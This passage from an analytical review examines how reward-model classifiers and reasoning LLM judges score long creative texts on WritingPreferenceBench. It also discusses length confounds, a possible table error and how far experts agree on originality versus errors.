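The classifiers averaged 52.7%, close to guessing, and the generative models averaged 64.6%. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with 81.8%, but 81.8% is one model's result in one language. The claim that reasoning judges did much better is therefore only partly right. In English, the best classifier did as well as the larger of the two DeepSeek-based models and better than the smaller one.

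Reasoning alone doesn't explain the best result either. Two of the generative models are the same size and both reason before choosing, yet their English scores are 25 points apart. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general language models as judges, including several that reason at length. The 14 models averaged 53.9%, and those that reason did not consistently do better than the others. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English. It is unclear why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did better.

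Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. They point out that such models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test in which answers often differ in safety, accuracy or how well they follow instructions. A model that relies on these differences should do badly on a test without them, and the classifiers did.

The edit-based study supports this. Skywork scored 93% on RewardBench and did well at telling human text from AI text. But when both texts came from capable human writers, it agreed with the experts only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

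Still, the two tests differ in more than errors. The texts in WritingPreferenceBench are long, often over a thousand words, and judging them takes literary taste, which the reward models' training may hardly have covered. One of the classifiers, AceMath, was built for mathematics. A cleaner test would use the same creative texts twice, once unchanged and once with errors added to the worse text in each pair. If the classifiers did well only the second time, that would be strong evidence that they depend on errors.

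The pairs were also less closely matched for length than Ying and colleagues' description suggests. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that favors long texts could have scored higher because of this difference, which may account for some of the 81.8%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and repeats the claim that they are matched for length.

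The rejected texts still had faults. The first screening removed only grammatical errors that impeded comprehension, factual inconsistencies and clear violations of the prompt. A score of 1 on the annotators' scale could mean awkward wording or a rigid template, and rejected Chinese texts averaged 1.1. A model good at detecting errors should have had usable evidence in at least some pairs. The classifiers' failure may therefore reflect a general weakness at judging long creative texts, as well as a reliance on errors.

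The table may also contain a mistake. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models. Leaving out both models' English results raises the classifiers' average only to 54.7%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

### Do experts agree less about originality than about errors?

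It seems natural to expect so, and Pedersen left plus points out of his subtitle model for this reason. The figures don't show whether it's true, because the studies measured agreement in different ways on different texts.

The slop study comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same copy-editors judged several qualities in the same texts. Of the seven faults the study covers, low density is the closest to blandness.

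| Fault | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Low density | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Incoherence | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Unsuitable tone | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Poor structure | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The editors' agreement about density was 0.20 lower than their agreement about factual errors when measured by AC1, but the difference was 0.01 when measured by kappa. On both measures, they agreed at least as well about density as about structure or coherence, which are conventional faults. But density is only loosely related to originality, because a text can be full of information and have no new ideas.

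When three writers edited the same 50 AI paragraphs in the 2024 study, the overlap between the passages they picked averaged 0.57. It fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category. The disagreement was partly about labels. All three writers edited a simile about "an unsolvable riddle", but one called it a cliché and another called it unnecessary exposition.

On the Torrance-based tests, experts agreed on single tests with an average kappa of 0.41, and their total scores for a story had a correlation of 0.69. Agreement looks better here than it did for slop, but the stories were easier to tell apart, since the professionals' stories passed nearly three times as many tests as the best model's. Experts would probably agree less if all the stories were good. The average kappa covers all four dimensions, so agreement on originality alone may have been higher or lower.

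The Pron experiment suggests that critics may disagree about which texts deserve the highest scores. They gave GPT-4's synopses the top score for creativity eleven times, but no two critics gave it to the same synopsis. Reviewers of the Vonnegut translations, however, agreed more about creative shifts than about errors in most cases, though a creative shift need not be original.

In the Persian study, seven language models' ratings of human texts also matched human ratings better for originality (an average correlation of 0.40) than for emotion (0.20) or attractiveness (0.07). Originality may be easier to judge in short texts, since a reader can often spot a fresh image in a single sentence, while the originality of a novel may lie in its plot.

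A direct comparison would require the same experts to mark errors and rate originality in the same texts, with the same measure of agreement for both. Several of the texts should be good, because a reward for originality has to distinguish between good texts. If experts disagreed about which of these was more original, averaging several judges' scores would give a steadier reward than using one judge's score.
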